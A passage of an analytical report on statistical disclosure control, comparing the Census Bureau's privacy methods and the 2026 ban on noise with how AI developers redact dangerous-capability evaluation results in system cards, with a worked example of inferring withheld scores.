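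These points weaken the claim that no other method could have worked, but they cast less doubt on the finding that the 2010 rules failed, because anyone can rerun the reconstruction with public programs.

Outside researchers have mostly compared accuracy. Ballesteros, Dwork and colleagues (2025) wrote their own swapping program, because the Bureau never released its version, and compared it with TopDown. They found that the two methods can produce errors of similar size in different directions. In slides on the National Academies website, Radway and Christ compared counts of children aged 4 and 5. Both methods produced larger errors in smaller populations, but the accuracy of swapping depended more on its settings.

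Theoretical work also narrows the contrast between swapping and noise. In *Can Swapping be Differentially Private?* (2023), Bailie, Gong and Meng proved that a form of swapping satisfies differential privacy if the totals it leaves unchanged are taken as given. This guarantee doesn't limit what the unchanged totals reveal, and in 2010 those included each block's total and adult populations. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025), a later paper from the same project, adds that differential privacy does not control absolute measures of an attack's success, such as the share of records it rebuilds. The 22 percent precision under the 2020 system is therefore a result for one attack on one dataset, and differential privacy does not guarantee it for others.

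Of the independent studies, only Christ and colleagues simulated an attack on both methods, and their ranking agrees with the Bureau's. Nobody outside the Bureau can repeat the full comparison, because checking the matches requires the original responses. Those responses aren't needed to test whether records can be rebuilt from coarser tables. A researcher could combine the published 2010 tables into wider age groups and larger areas, run the public programs on them and measure solution variability. That would show how much detail must be removed before many different sets of records fit the tables.

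## How the 2020 method fared in use: accuracy, lawsuits and the ban on noise

Mapmakers, planners and researchers have worked with noisy census figures since August 2021. Demographers complained about figures for single blocks, some politicians claimed that the noise had moved seats in Congress, and in June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned the noise. How much the noise matters depends mostly on the size of the area.

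### Errors in blocks and errors in districts

In 2017 the Bureau said it would keep each block's total and voting-age populations exact, as it had in 2010, but it later decided to keep only state totals exact. Muralidhar and Ruggles list some of the results: people in blocks that are entirely under water, blocks with children but no adults, blocks with people but no households, and blocks with households but no people. They cite an estimate that more than 10 percent of the data may contain such inconsistencies, but don't specify whether that means blocks or people. They also cite two studies by Kenny and colleagues, from 2021 and 2024, as evidence that block figures on minorities are quite inaccurate.

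That last finding is unsurprising given the system's settings. The noise in each detailed block count has a standard deviation of about 3, which is as large as the group in a block with three Asian residents. The Bureau has advised users not to rely on figures for single blocks.

Percentage errors shrink quickly as areas grow. A congressional district has about 760,000 residents. A mapmaker might assemble one from 500 of the system's block groups, whose total populations carry noise with a standard deviation of 1.8. If the errors are independent, the error in the district's total has a standard deviation of about 40 people, or 0.005 percent. Published block totals are off by about five people on average, so the total for a city council ward made of 20 blocks with 50 residents each would typically be off by about 22 people, or 2 percent. If all 20 errors went in the same direction, it would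 be off by about 100.

A census also misses some people and counts others twice, errors that have nothing to do with privacy. The 2020 census had no statistically significant national undercount. But it undercounted renters, young children, Black and Hispanic people, and American Indians living on reservations, according to *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) from CCF, a child health policy center at Georgetown University. If the census misses 1 percent of a county of 20,000, the count is 200 people short, while the noise changes a county's total by fewer than two people on average. In a block of 50, missing 1 percent means missing half a person, and the noise is ten times larger. The two errors are about equal in a block of 500.

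This comparison supports the Bureau for counties and large districts, but it does not settle the argument, because the Bureau added noise deliberately, on top of an undercount that nobody intended. The Bureau did publish the size of its noise, which it never did for swapping. However, users of the 2010 tables had exact population totals for every block.

Accuracy improved because the Bureau loosened the privacy limit. Muralidhar and Ruggles put the final ε for data on people at 39.91, up from about 4 for the first demonstration file. At 39.91, one person's record could in principle make a result about 200 quadrillion times as likely. They conclude that the 2020 release "offers neither privacy nor accuracy". Their privacy claim relies on a limit that the noise almost never reaches, and the attack that succeeded on the 2010 tables did no better than guessing on tables from the new system. Their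 accuracy claim is fair for single blocks but much less so for larger areas.

Ruggles now seems less worried. Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning news site, describes him in *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* as satisfied, after years of tests, that the noise is too small to compromise the data. His change of mind counts for more than the Bureau's assurances because he had been one of the method's most prominent critics.

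### Did the noise move political power?

The Census Bureau added no noise to the 2020 state totals that decide how many House seats each state gets. The privacy method therefore could not have miscounted 14 states or handed Democrats extra seats, as Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, claimed on X in October 2025 when he wrote that a "shady 'privacy' formula" had scrambled the data. Any miscounts of states had other causes.

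A second claim is that the noise tilted redistricting within states toward Democrats. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by Russell Vought, now the White House budget director, made this argument in August 2025 and called on the Department of Commerce to ban the method. The claim is possible, since the redistricting data do contain noise, but an error of 40 people in 760,000 is too small to matter for nearly any district. Ruggles told Talking Points Memo that the chance of the noise affecting a district with a minority majority was "about the likelihood of an election being determined by one vote". The system's final adjustment also tends to take people away from racially mixed block groups, which often vote Democratic, so if it affected congressional maps at all, it more likely hurt Democrats.

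Small local districts are the exception. A 2 percent error in a ward could matter in a close dispute over whether wards have equal populations, though it could help either party.

### The lawsuits

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy in the redistricting data, and 16 other states filed a brief in support. In June a district court refused to block the data. Alabama dropped the case, and the Bureau released the data in August.

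The second challenge came in September 2025, when College Republican groups in Florida sued with the help of America First Legal, a legal organization that President Trump's aide Stephen Miller helped found. The suit, *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, challenged differential privacy and imputation. Imputation fills in missing responses with estimates, and the Bureau had used it for residents of group quarters such as dormitories and nursing homes. The plaintiffs argued that neither method produces the "actual Enumeration" that the Constitution requires. According to *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, they wanted the court to bar both methods from the 2030 census and to have the 2020 figures revised. A retirees' association and two students joined the case to defend the census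 because they feared that the government might settle, but the government asked the court to dismiss the case.

On 3 February 2026 the court dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had sued too late, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026). America First Legal refiled the same month. The new version focused on imputation, which, unlike the noise, can affect a state's total and so its number of House seats. The plaintiffs say that an accurate count would have given Florida one more seat. In July the judges dismissed this version too, and this time the plaintiffs cannot refile, according to Straight Arrow's *GOP takes fight to overturn Florida's 2020 census to Supreme Court*.

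In August the plaintiffs appealed the dismissal directly to the Supreme Court, and the government asked the Court to affirm it. *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, by Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, raises two questions, neither of them about noise: whether the plaintiffs have standing to challenge imputation, and whether they sued in time. The appeal was still pending in mid-October, when the voters who had joined the defense filed their own brief, according to Pedroso's *ICYMI* (2026), written for the National Redistricting Foundation, which supports those voters.

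The Florida case therefore produced no ruling on whether adding noise is constitutional. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the Department of Commerce had already banned the method for future products.

### What the order bans and allows

The Secretary of Commerce issued Department Administrative Order 216-26 on 4 June 2026, effective the same day. It covers all statistical products that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis release to the public, but not data that they share with each other or with the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Department of Commerce defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset by "adding random values, or noise, to certain entries". The definition does not mention swapping or synthetic data, which the Census Bureau added in August.

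The order ranks the methods:

1. Coarsening is the preferred method for every product.
2. Suppression is a last resort, allowed only if a law prohibits coarsening or if coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.
3. Noise infusion is not allowed for any product.

The ranking is based on the type of method, not the size of the error. Rounding a county's population to the nearest ten, a form of coarsening, changes it by 2.5 people on average, while the noise in the 2020 system changed county populations by about 1.75 people in the Bureau's test. An agency that follows the ranking must prefer the rounded figure even though the noisy one is closer to the truth on average. Rounding does have the advantage that a reader who sees 3,870 knows the true count is within five of it. With noise, the reader knows only how likely an error of each size is.

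The order also bars any interpretation of it that conflicts with a law, so the confidentiality rules of Title 13 still apply. Before each release, the agency's director must obtain a separate evaluation of the laws governing that product. But the order does not require anyone to test whether a reader could reconstruct the underlying records from the product. Evaluating products one at a time also misses the main lesson of the 2010 experiment, where the risk came from combining tables that each looked harmless.

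### What changes for each product

In its August 2026 account, the Census Bureau says the order applies only to new products, so the published 2020 census and 2024 survey data stay as they are. The Bureau can also keep using internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more. Outside researchers who work with confidential data in the Bureau's secure centers can still use noise, and so can employees who write papers under their own names.

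| Product | The Bureau's plan |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | Demonstration data in mid-2027, for public comment |
| American Community Survey, a large yearly survey on subjects such as income, education and commuting | Gradual change of method, complete by 2029 |
| Other household surveys | Risk assessments, then new methods |
| Economic indicators | Mostly no change, because they already use suppression |
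| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| County Business Patterns | Search for alternatives to noise |
| Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics, job statistics based on state unemployment insurance records | Noise continues where agreements with states require it, until the parties update them |

The last row matters because a ban on noise could remove most of the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which belong to the same program of job statistics. In a simulation without noise, the Bureau could publish only about 10 percent of the current data, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). The agreements with the states delay that loss but do not prevent it.

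The American Community Survey has already been disrupted. The Bureau usually publishes the first figures for the previous year in September, but in August 2026 it postponed them without giving a new date. They came out at the end of October, six weeks late. The Bureau listed the release date of the next batch, normally due in December, as "TBD", according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*. The head of the survey left on 13 November. Some of the site's anonymous sources say she had clashed with political appointees over the order, while others describe more general tension.

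### The case for the ban

Officials have given brief reasons for the ban. Commerce Department spokesperson Kristen Eichamer told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion—even when not mandated by law" had undermined confidence in the Department's products. She did not respond when NPR asked for examples. The Census Bureau cites concerns that noise made its statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

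The critics of the 2020 method have made better arguments than the Department has. A census is supposed to be a count, and an agency that adds noise publishes figures it knows to be wrong. Residents of a small town can see a block with people but no homes in the published figures, and explaining standard deviations won't make that look like a careful count. Coarsened figures are less detailed, but a total for a larger area can be exactly what the census recorded. Readers can also understand coarsening without mathematics.

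The method's privacy protection is also open to criticism. The Bureau chose differential privacy for its strong guarantee, then repeatedly raised the privacy-loss budget, ε, because users could not work with the results. If useful data required an ε of nearly 40, supporters of the ban can reasonably ask how much protection the guarantee still offered. They can add that nobody has documented a case of reidentification from the published tables, and that Title 13 does not require noise, since an agency can also comply by publishing less.

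The Department's case is stronger for business data than for the census. It points out that different products are covered by different laws, which require different levels of protection. A method that the Bureau needed for census blocks might be excessive elsewhere. But this supports choosing a method for each product, and the order bans noise for all of them.

### The case against it

Opponents of the ban accept that noise makes statistics less accurate, but they argue that the ban removes the method that protects confidentiality with the least loss of accuracy, while the law still requires the Bureau to protect it. In a joint statement, five organizations of statistics users and population researchers predicted "either less privacy for our personal information, or less usable data, or both". The Population Association of America's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical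 Products* also calls for the Department to rescind the order, or at least to publish a plan and invite comments before changing any product. Privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that removing tools doesn't remove the tradeoffs.

Small places have the most to lose from the ban on noise. In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 residents, and agencies may struggle to publish even county data for them, according to the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026). Schools that plan by single year of age may get data only for five- or ten-year age groups. Local officials could apply to use the confidential data in a secure research center, but rural governments rarely have the staff or money for that.

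At a statistics conference in August 2026, Bureau officials conceded that they will no longer be able to publish some data that the Bureau has released in the past. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* relies on notes taken by people in the audience. According to those notes, an official added that small populations are the hardest to protect and also "the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance". Noise also hurts small populations most, and this is the Bureau's best reply. A noisy figure for a tribal area may be too inaccurate to use on its own, but users can combine it with others or average it over several areas, which is impossible if the Bureau withholds it.

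The American Community Survey is harder to protect than the census because it asks many more questions, and each additional answer makes a respondent easier to recognize. Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who advised the Bureau on differential privacy, told Talking Points Memo that he feared protecting the survey would require "very, very aggressive coarsening and suppression."

Banning noise may not improve accuracy. A 2030 census without noise or swapping would return to the methods of 1980, the last time the Bureau published redistricting data without noise. Those tables had much less detail on race and geography, and no separate figures for people of voting age. Anyone who needed a figure for a neighborhood would have to estimate it from a larger area, and that estimate could easily be less accurate than the noisy figure.

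The objection about process is easier to check. The order took effect without public comment. The Bureau says the Department developed the policy with the Bureau's technical guidance. But the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, which had decided on the protection for both 2010 and 2020, does not appear to have reviewed the policy, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Quietly Changes Charter for Key Policy Committee*. In late July a new charter made a political appointee the committee's co-chair. When the order came out, he was a senior adviser in the office responsible for it. The Bureau's switch to differential privacy had also annoyed many users, but they could test demonstration files and object before the Bureau settled on a final version. Supporters of the ban have published no comparable test of what coarsening would do to census tables.

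Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked the agencies whether they had enough technical evidence for the directive and consulted enough experts. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a new president could revoke the order before the 2030 census. But the Bureau would then have little time to restore a system that took several years to build.

Some opponents suspect another motive, and Georgetown CCF concludes that one purpose of the ban is to help identify noncitizens. The Center for Renewing America, an influential supporter of the ban, has written that even if the census asks about citizenship, nobody will be able to determine a particular person's status while the Bureau uses differential privacy. This shows that the Center saw the protection of individuals as an obstacle, but it does not establish the Department's own motive. Title 13 forbids publishing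 a particular person's citizenship status whether or not the Bureau adds noise to its statistics.

### If the census stops asking about race

In September 2026 the Bureau proposed two rules that would change what the 2030 census has to protect. One would exclude most foreign citizens without permanent residence (a green card) from the counts that decide House seats. The other would end the questions on race and ethnicity, which the census has asked in some form since 1790. In the summary of *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the Bureau calls race an "immaterial" characteristic and says the count should be colorblind. The notice also cites the "(potentially) sensitive nature" of the topic and a reduced need for the information, as quoted in WYSO's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), an NPR report. An August draft also listed the lawsuits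 over differential privacy among its reasons.

Dropping the race and ethnicity questions would remove the main target of the 2010 attack. The 9,576 types of person in the reconstruction would shrink to 76 combinations of sex and age group. A table of sex by age for each block would then amount to a complete list of its residents, so every block would have only one possible reconstruction. But attackers would learn almost nothing from the list, because they would already need a person's sex and age to find the right row. Answers about household relationships would still need protection.

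The proposal would eliminate the census figures on race. Civil rights groups, health researchers and mapmakers who must comply with the Voting Rights Act all use these figures, and for them the effect would be the same as suppressing every table on race in the country. The proposal would also make coarsening look more successful than it is, because the Bureau would have removed the hardest part of the problem beforehand.

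The other rule could add immigration status, which is more dangerous to reveal, to the confidential records. The Bureau has to know people's status to leave them out because of it, and Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Directs Staff to Keep Quiet During Comment Period* reports that it is considering a question about it. If the Bureau then published totals showing that a block had 30 residents and that 29 of them counted toward House seats, subtraction would show that one resident lacked the required status. A neighbor who knew of only one foreign student on the block would know who it was. Publishing the totals for larger areas instead would hide that person, but only if the Bureau used the same boundaries for every table that includes the excluded residents. If it also broke down status by sex and age group, the subtraction that recovered race from the 2010 tables would recover immigration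 status.

The Bureau first gave the public until 13 October to comment, and *The proposal* (2026), from the campaign site Hands Off Our Census, lists a later deadline of 2 November. The Bureau must send Congress its list of topics for the 2030 questionnaire by April 2027, a few months before it plans to release the demonstration data. It will therefore have to propose the topics before the public has seen how well coarsening protects the answers.

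## What AI audit reports publish and what they withhold

The Census Bureau mainly has to protect individual responses, which are defined by law, while AI developers have several kinds of secrets and mostly decide for themselves what to withhold. They test a new model before releasing it and publish the results in a system card, also called a model report, which can run to 200 pages. Some of the tests measure whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computers. Publishing those questions could help people who want to cause harm, and later models might learn the answers in training. Developers therefore describe these tests in general terms and publish the scores.

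### Scores in four system cards

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares only the chemistry and biology benchmarks in three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, is a more recent report. All four reports include a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures.

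| Report | Automated tests in chemistry and biology | Margin of error on the virology test | Human score on the virology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 6 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 5 | Yes | Yes |

A score on the virology test means little without the exact method. When OpenAI had o3 choose a single correct answer to each question, o3 scored 59 percent, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later used the harder version it recommends, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent.

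An outsider needs the number of questions and the scoring rule to turn a percentage score into an equation and work backward to individual results. Reed and colleagues list the number of questions among the basic details that developers could easily add.

Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards in areas such as biology. On two long virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, compared with 0.55 for Claude Opus 5, 0.59 for Claude Mythos 5 and 0.221 for the average expert. The 0.58 is an average over repeated trials, so it may not correspond to a whole number of correct answers. Several scores on tests about known weapons come from an earlier copy of the model without safeguards, because other versions tended to refuse the questions.

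### What developers hold back

AI audit reports withhold five kinds of material: the score on one part of a test, results on individual items, the identity of a model, data about human participants, and the content of tests or methods.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Reed and colleagues object that readers cannot tell what subtasks the set contains, such as recalling facts or planning steps. Publishing no breakdown protects the subtask scores better than publishing all but one, because a reader who knew the size of each subtask could calculate the missing score from the overall score.

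The Mythos 5.1 card also omits the scores from a trial in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease. Anthropic reports that the specialist teams scored slightly higher, but that the best of the other teams beat one specialist team on every measure. Ranking the teams in words is a form of coarsening, and it still reveals part of the order of the hidden scores.

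A perfect score can reveal the results on single items. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past the safety checks of companies that make it to order. It covers ten pathogens and five grading criteria. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen, but gives this as a proportion rather than a result for each pathogen. It also reports that every model had the highest possible result on two of the criteria, so readers know Mythos 5.1's results on those two for all ten pathogens. The same thing happens when everyone in a census block gives the same answer. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims 100 percent on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, which shows the result on every item unless rounding hides a failure.

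Companies sometimes keep a model's identity secret because they have not announced the model. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic discussed an unreleased model under the name "Model 2". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes it as more capable than Mythos 5. A reader could try to identify such a model the way the census attack put names to records, by matching its scores to scores the company later publishes under the model's name.

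A single score would be weak evidence for a match. When Anthropic updated how it runs the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. A match across a dozen tests would be much stronger evidence if the company had run them all the same way.

Members of Congress have asked Anthropic for missing labels of this kind. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three security incidents. In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, the lawmakers ask which models, time period and types of test the total covers, and what instructions the models received. A breakdown by model and type of test would probably put each incident in a cell by itself. A census agency would avoid publishing such a table, but the lawmakers want to know exactly which model was involved. They have a stronger claim to that information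 than any outsider has to an individual's census response.

The people who take part in these tests are closer to census respondents. Anthropic asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate how much the model helped, on a scale from 0 to 4. The card plots each rating as a separate dot, which amounts to publishing microdata without names. Anthropic also reports that two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3 on the scale, while a third gave it 0. If those three were the whole chemistry panel, the one who gave 0 knows both colleagues' ratings. Someone who knew who was on the panel and heard one of them complain about the model could infer all three.

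A wrong guess about an expert's rating does less harm than a leaked census answer, and Anthropic has reason to show the spread of ratings because a median alone would have hidden the disagreement among the chemists. For a test on designing RNA sequences, Anthropic compared the model with 57 people it describes as the leading edge of the US market for combined skills in biology and machine learning. People in such a narrow field may know who took part, so publishing individual results would be riskier there than in a general survey.

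Developers are most open about withholding the content of tests and methods. None of the three reports from 2025 printed an example question. Anthropic says it redacted text from its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) that would either directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. It gave the same reasons in its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic withheld an entire appendix, including the appendix's title.

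Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report left out an entire incident. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the report and published the criticisms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review rated the incident among the most informative about the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. In the terms of disclosure avoidance, Anthropic used suppression where, according to the review, coarsening would have been enough. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

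Readers can't reconstruct the wording of test questions from scores. If each of 33 questions is marked right or wrong, the number of correct answers has only 34 possible values, far too little information to recover the wording of even one question. At most, scores might show how many questions there were or how hard they were. Readers might, however, be able to calculate missing scores and results on single items from a score table. Model identities and participants' ratings are at risk mainly because someone could match the report with other information.

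### What the reporting standard asks for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version, from August 2025, has 28 criteria. A report meets them only if the information is in the report itself, not in another paper.

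Under the standard, a report should give the number of questions, the most relevant scores, a margin of error and the number of test runs. It should also give results under other conditions or state that nobody tested them. If it compares the model with people, it should give their number, qualifications and scores. No report from spring 2025 came close to meeting all of these criteria. Reed and colleagues found that 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met in at least one report, and the other seven in none.

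McCaslin and colleagues also specify what developers may leave out. A report should include one example question and answer, but the developer can black out major parts of it. The developer can also omit details likely to identify the people who graded the answers. Sensitive material can stay out if the developer shares it with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body confirms what it saw.

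More complete reports publish more numbers about the same hidden questions. In one of the paper's invented examples, a developer gives the average, the margin of error and the best score for each of three test setups. In another, the developer adds that the best run got seven more questions right than the average, mostly in the two most worrying subject categories. This partly breaks down the results by category, in a report that might otherwise withhold category scores.

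A third invented example describes a comparison group of 15 experts, of whom two are virologists, two work outside the United States and three have served on committees that oversee research with possible military uses. Specialists might well recognize someone from that description. McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit identifying details about graders, but do not repeat this permission in their instructions on comparison groups. If a report gave the average score by field, each virologist could work out the other's score from their own.

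The paper's examples of information too dangerous to publish are instructions for acquiring weapons, details of critical steps in an attack and little-known facts about specific pathogens. All of these are text that a developer can black out, and none are numbers that readers could use to work out other numbers.

### What three state laws require

California enacted SB 53, which applies to developers of the largest AI models, on 29 September 2025 (full text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information is enough. The law does not require any particular score or breakdown,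 so a company could comply with far fewer numbers than the four reports above contain.

SB 53 lets developers redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Adding random noise to scores would be harder to fit into these rules, because the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A developer that secretly added noise might break that rule, but probably would not if it disclosed the noise and its size.

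SB 53 also requires the state to publish statistics. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about serious AI safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. The emergency services office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, but the law does not explain how to tell whether a total would do so. Only a few companies build models of this size. If two of them account for all the incidents in a category, each can subtract its own and learn the other's number. An employer might be able to guess who made a single whistleblower report from a small safety team. The legislature relied on the old assumption that aggregation by itself protects individual records.

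The version of New York's RAISE Act that lawmakers first approved let developers redact their safety protocols where necessary to protect public safety, among other reasons (reproduced in AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*). Governor Kathy Hochul and the bill's sponsor then agreed to replace much of the text with language similar to California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). California's rules are therefore probably a better guide to the final law than the first version is. A new state office can write detailed rules, however, and could still require more specific reporting.

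Illinois went further with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual audits of large AI developers by an independent third party. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor examines the company's internal controls and whether it follows the safety framework that the law requires. The audit reports may therefore contain fewer test scores than system cards do.

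Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and give the report to the attorney general and a state agency, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). If the summary gives the total number of failed controls and the redacted copy gives the result for every control but one, readers can work out whether that control failed.

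### Who checks the redactions

Neither STREAM's 28 criteria nor the redaction rules in SB 53 require a developer to test whether someone could work out the withheld numbers from the published ones. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic explains how it ran and scored the expert ratings and the virology tests, but describes no such check for them.

Anthropic gave the full text of its 2025 pilot report to an internal team and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that its reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public version of a later risk report, and that they try to mark conclusions that depend on nonpublic evidence. Reviewers with the full text can judge whether a company has withheld too much. They could also try to reconstruct a blacked-out number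 from the rest of the report, but Anthropic's description of the task does not mention this.

Reviewing one document at a time would also miss what several reveal together. Anthropic reuses tests from card to card, so every new card adds scores on the same hidden material. The RNA test, for instance, first appeared in the card for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1. Companies also revise cards after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and clarified its section on alignment six days later. If a company instead dropped a faulty question and published a corrected score, readers who had both versions and knew the number of questions could work out how the model did on the dropped one.

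McCaslin and colleagues' survey of problems with evaluation reports covers vague comparisons with humans, poorly documented testing conditions and selective disclosure. It does not mention anyone working out withheld results from published scores. As with the census tables, the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has done it. Whitehill and others recovered hidden answers from contest scores, but they had written the scored submissions themselves. According to The Next Web, the review of Anthropic's August 2026 report found a different kind of leak, in which some evaluations had ended up in the company's training data.

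## What a table of subtask scores gives away: a worked test

Whether readers can work out a withheld result depends on which other numbers the report contains. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 private items, each marked pass or fail, and publishes this table:

| Subtask | Items | Passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| B | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| C | 10 | Withheld | Withheld |
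| D | 25 | 16 | 64% |
| E | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| F | 18 | 13 | 72% |
| Total | 100 | 62 | 62% |

The table is invented, and the calculations based on it are original analysis, not published findings, except where they come from a named source.

### The missing score

The five printed counts add up to 58, so the model must have passed 62 − 58 = 4 of the 10 items in C. Printing only percentages would not hide this, because no subtask has more than 25 items and each whole percentage matches only one count.

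If the developer rounds the overall score to the nearest 5 percent, it publishes 60 percent. The true total is then between 58 and 62, so C is between 0 and 4. The reader no longer knows the exact score on C but still knows that the model failed most of it. Rounding the overall score to the nearest 10 percent would allow up to 6 passes on C. Rounding the subtask scores to the nearest 5 percent hides nothing here, because 16 of 25 is the only count for D that rounds to 65 percent, and 13 of 18 is the only count for F that rounds to 70 percent.

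Complementary suppression works better. If the developer also withholds E and prints the exact total, the reader knows only that C and E have 10 passes between them. C can be anything from 0 to 10, so 11 tables fit, but some are more plausible than others. If the items in the two subtasks were equally hard, C would have between 3 and 6 passes about 92 percent of the time.

The reader also needs to know how the developer calculated the overall score. Some developers might average the six subtask percentages instead of counting items, which gives 59 percent here. A reader who mistook that for 59 of 100 items would conclude that the model passed 1 item in C, when only 4 of 10 fits the correct formula. Averages over repeated runs add up like counts, so subtraction gives the average for C. Best scores don't, because the best result in each subtask may come from a different run. If every number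 in the table were a best score, subtraction would show only that the best score on C was at least 4.

### Finding the number of items

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how many items a test has, but developers who omit the number may still reveal it. A score of 62 percent with a 95 percent margin of error of 9.5 points implies 99 to 101 items if the developer used the standard formula for a proportion.

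Readers can work out the size of a small test set from its scores, even if the developer publishes no margin of error. If a developer reports 43 percent on a set of at most 12 items, the model must have passed 3 of 7, because no other fraction with a denominator up to 12 rounds to 43 percent. This is the arithmetic of the GRIM test applied to scores. If the set could have up to 20 items, 6 of 14 would also fit. If a second model scored 50 percent on the same set, the set must have 14 items, because no model can pass exactly half of seven, and the first model must have passed six.

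### Results on single items

A reader who knows all six counts knows very little about individual items. The six subtasks allow 21 × 16 × 11 × 26 × 13 × 19 different tables, or about 23.7 million. A table therefore carries at most about 24.5 bits of information, while a hundred pass-or-fail results carry up to 100. About 660 sextillion (6.6 × 10²³) different lists of results fit this table.

These lists also differ widely. In subtask A, the six failures could be any six of the 20 items, so two lists that fit the scores can disagree on up to 12 of them. Over the whole test, two lists can disagree on up to 72 of the 100 items. Knowing the subtask counts barely improves guesses about individual items. Someone who knows only the total would guess that the model passed every item and be right 62 times. With all six counts, they would guess "fail" for every item in C and "pass" for the rest, and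 be right 64 times.

The exception is a score of 0 or 100 percent, like the one OpenAI claims on ExploitBench, which reveals the result on every item. Shmatikov makes the same point about sums of yes-or-no values in *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides. If two such values add up to 2, both must be 1. Scores near 0 or 100 percent also reveal a lot. With 19 passes out of 20, any given item has a 95 percent chance of being a pass.

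The tables that Abowd and colleagues used to rebuild the 2010 census records were much richer:

| | 2010 census tables | Invented audit report |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden records | 308.7 million people | 100 item results |
| Size of each record | About 15 yes-or-no facts | One pass or fail |
| Independent statistics per record | About 16 | 0.06 |
| Groups that include each record | Many overlapping ones | One subtask and the total |
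| How far two reconstructions can differ | At most 20.1% of records, in race or Hispanic origin only | 72% of results |
| What links a record to something outside | Block, sex and age | Nothing, unless the reader has the items |

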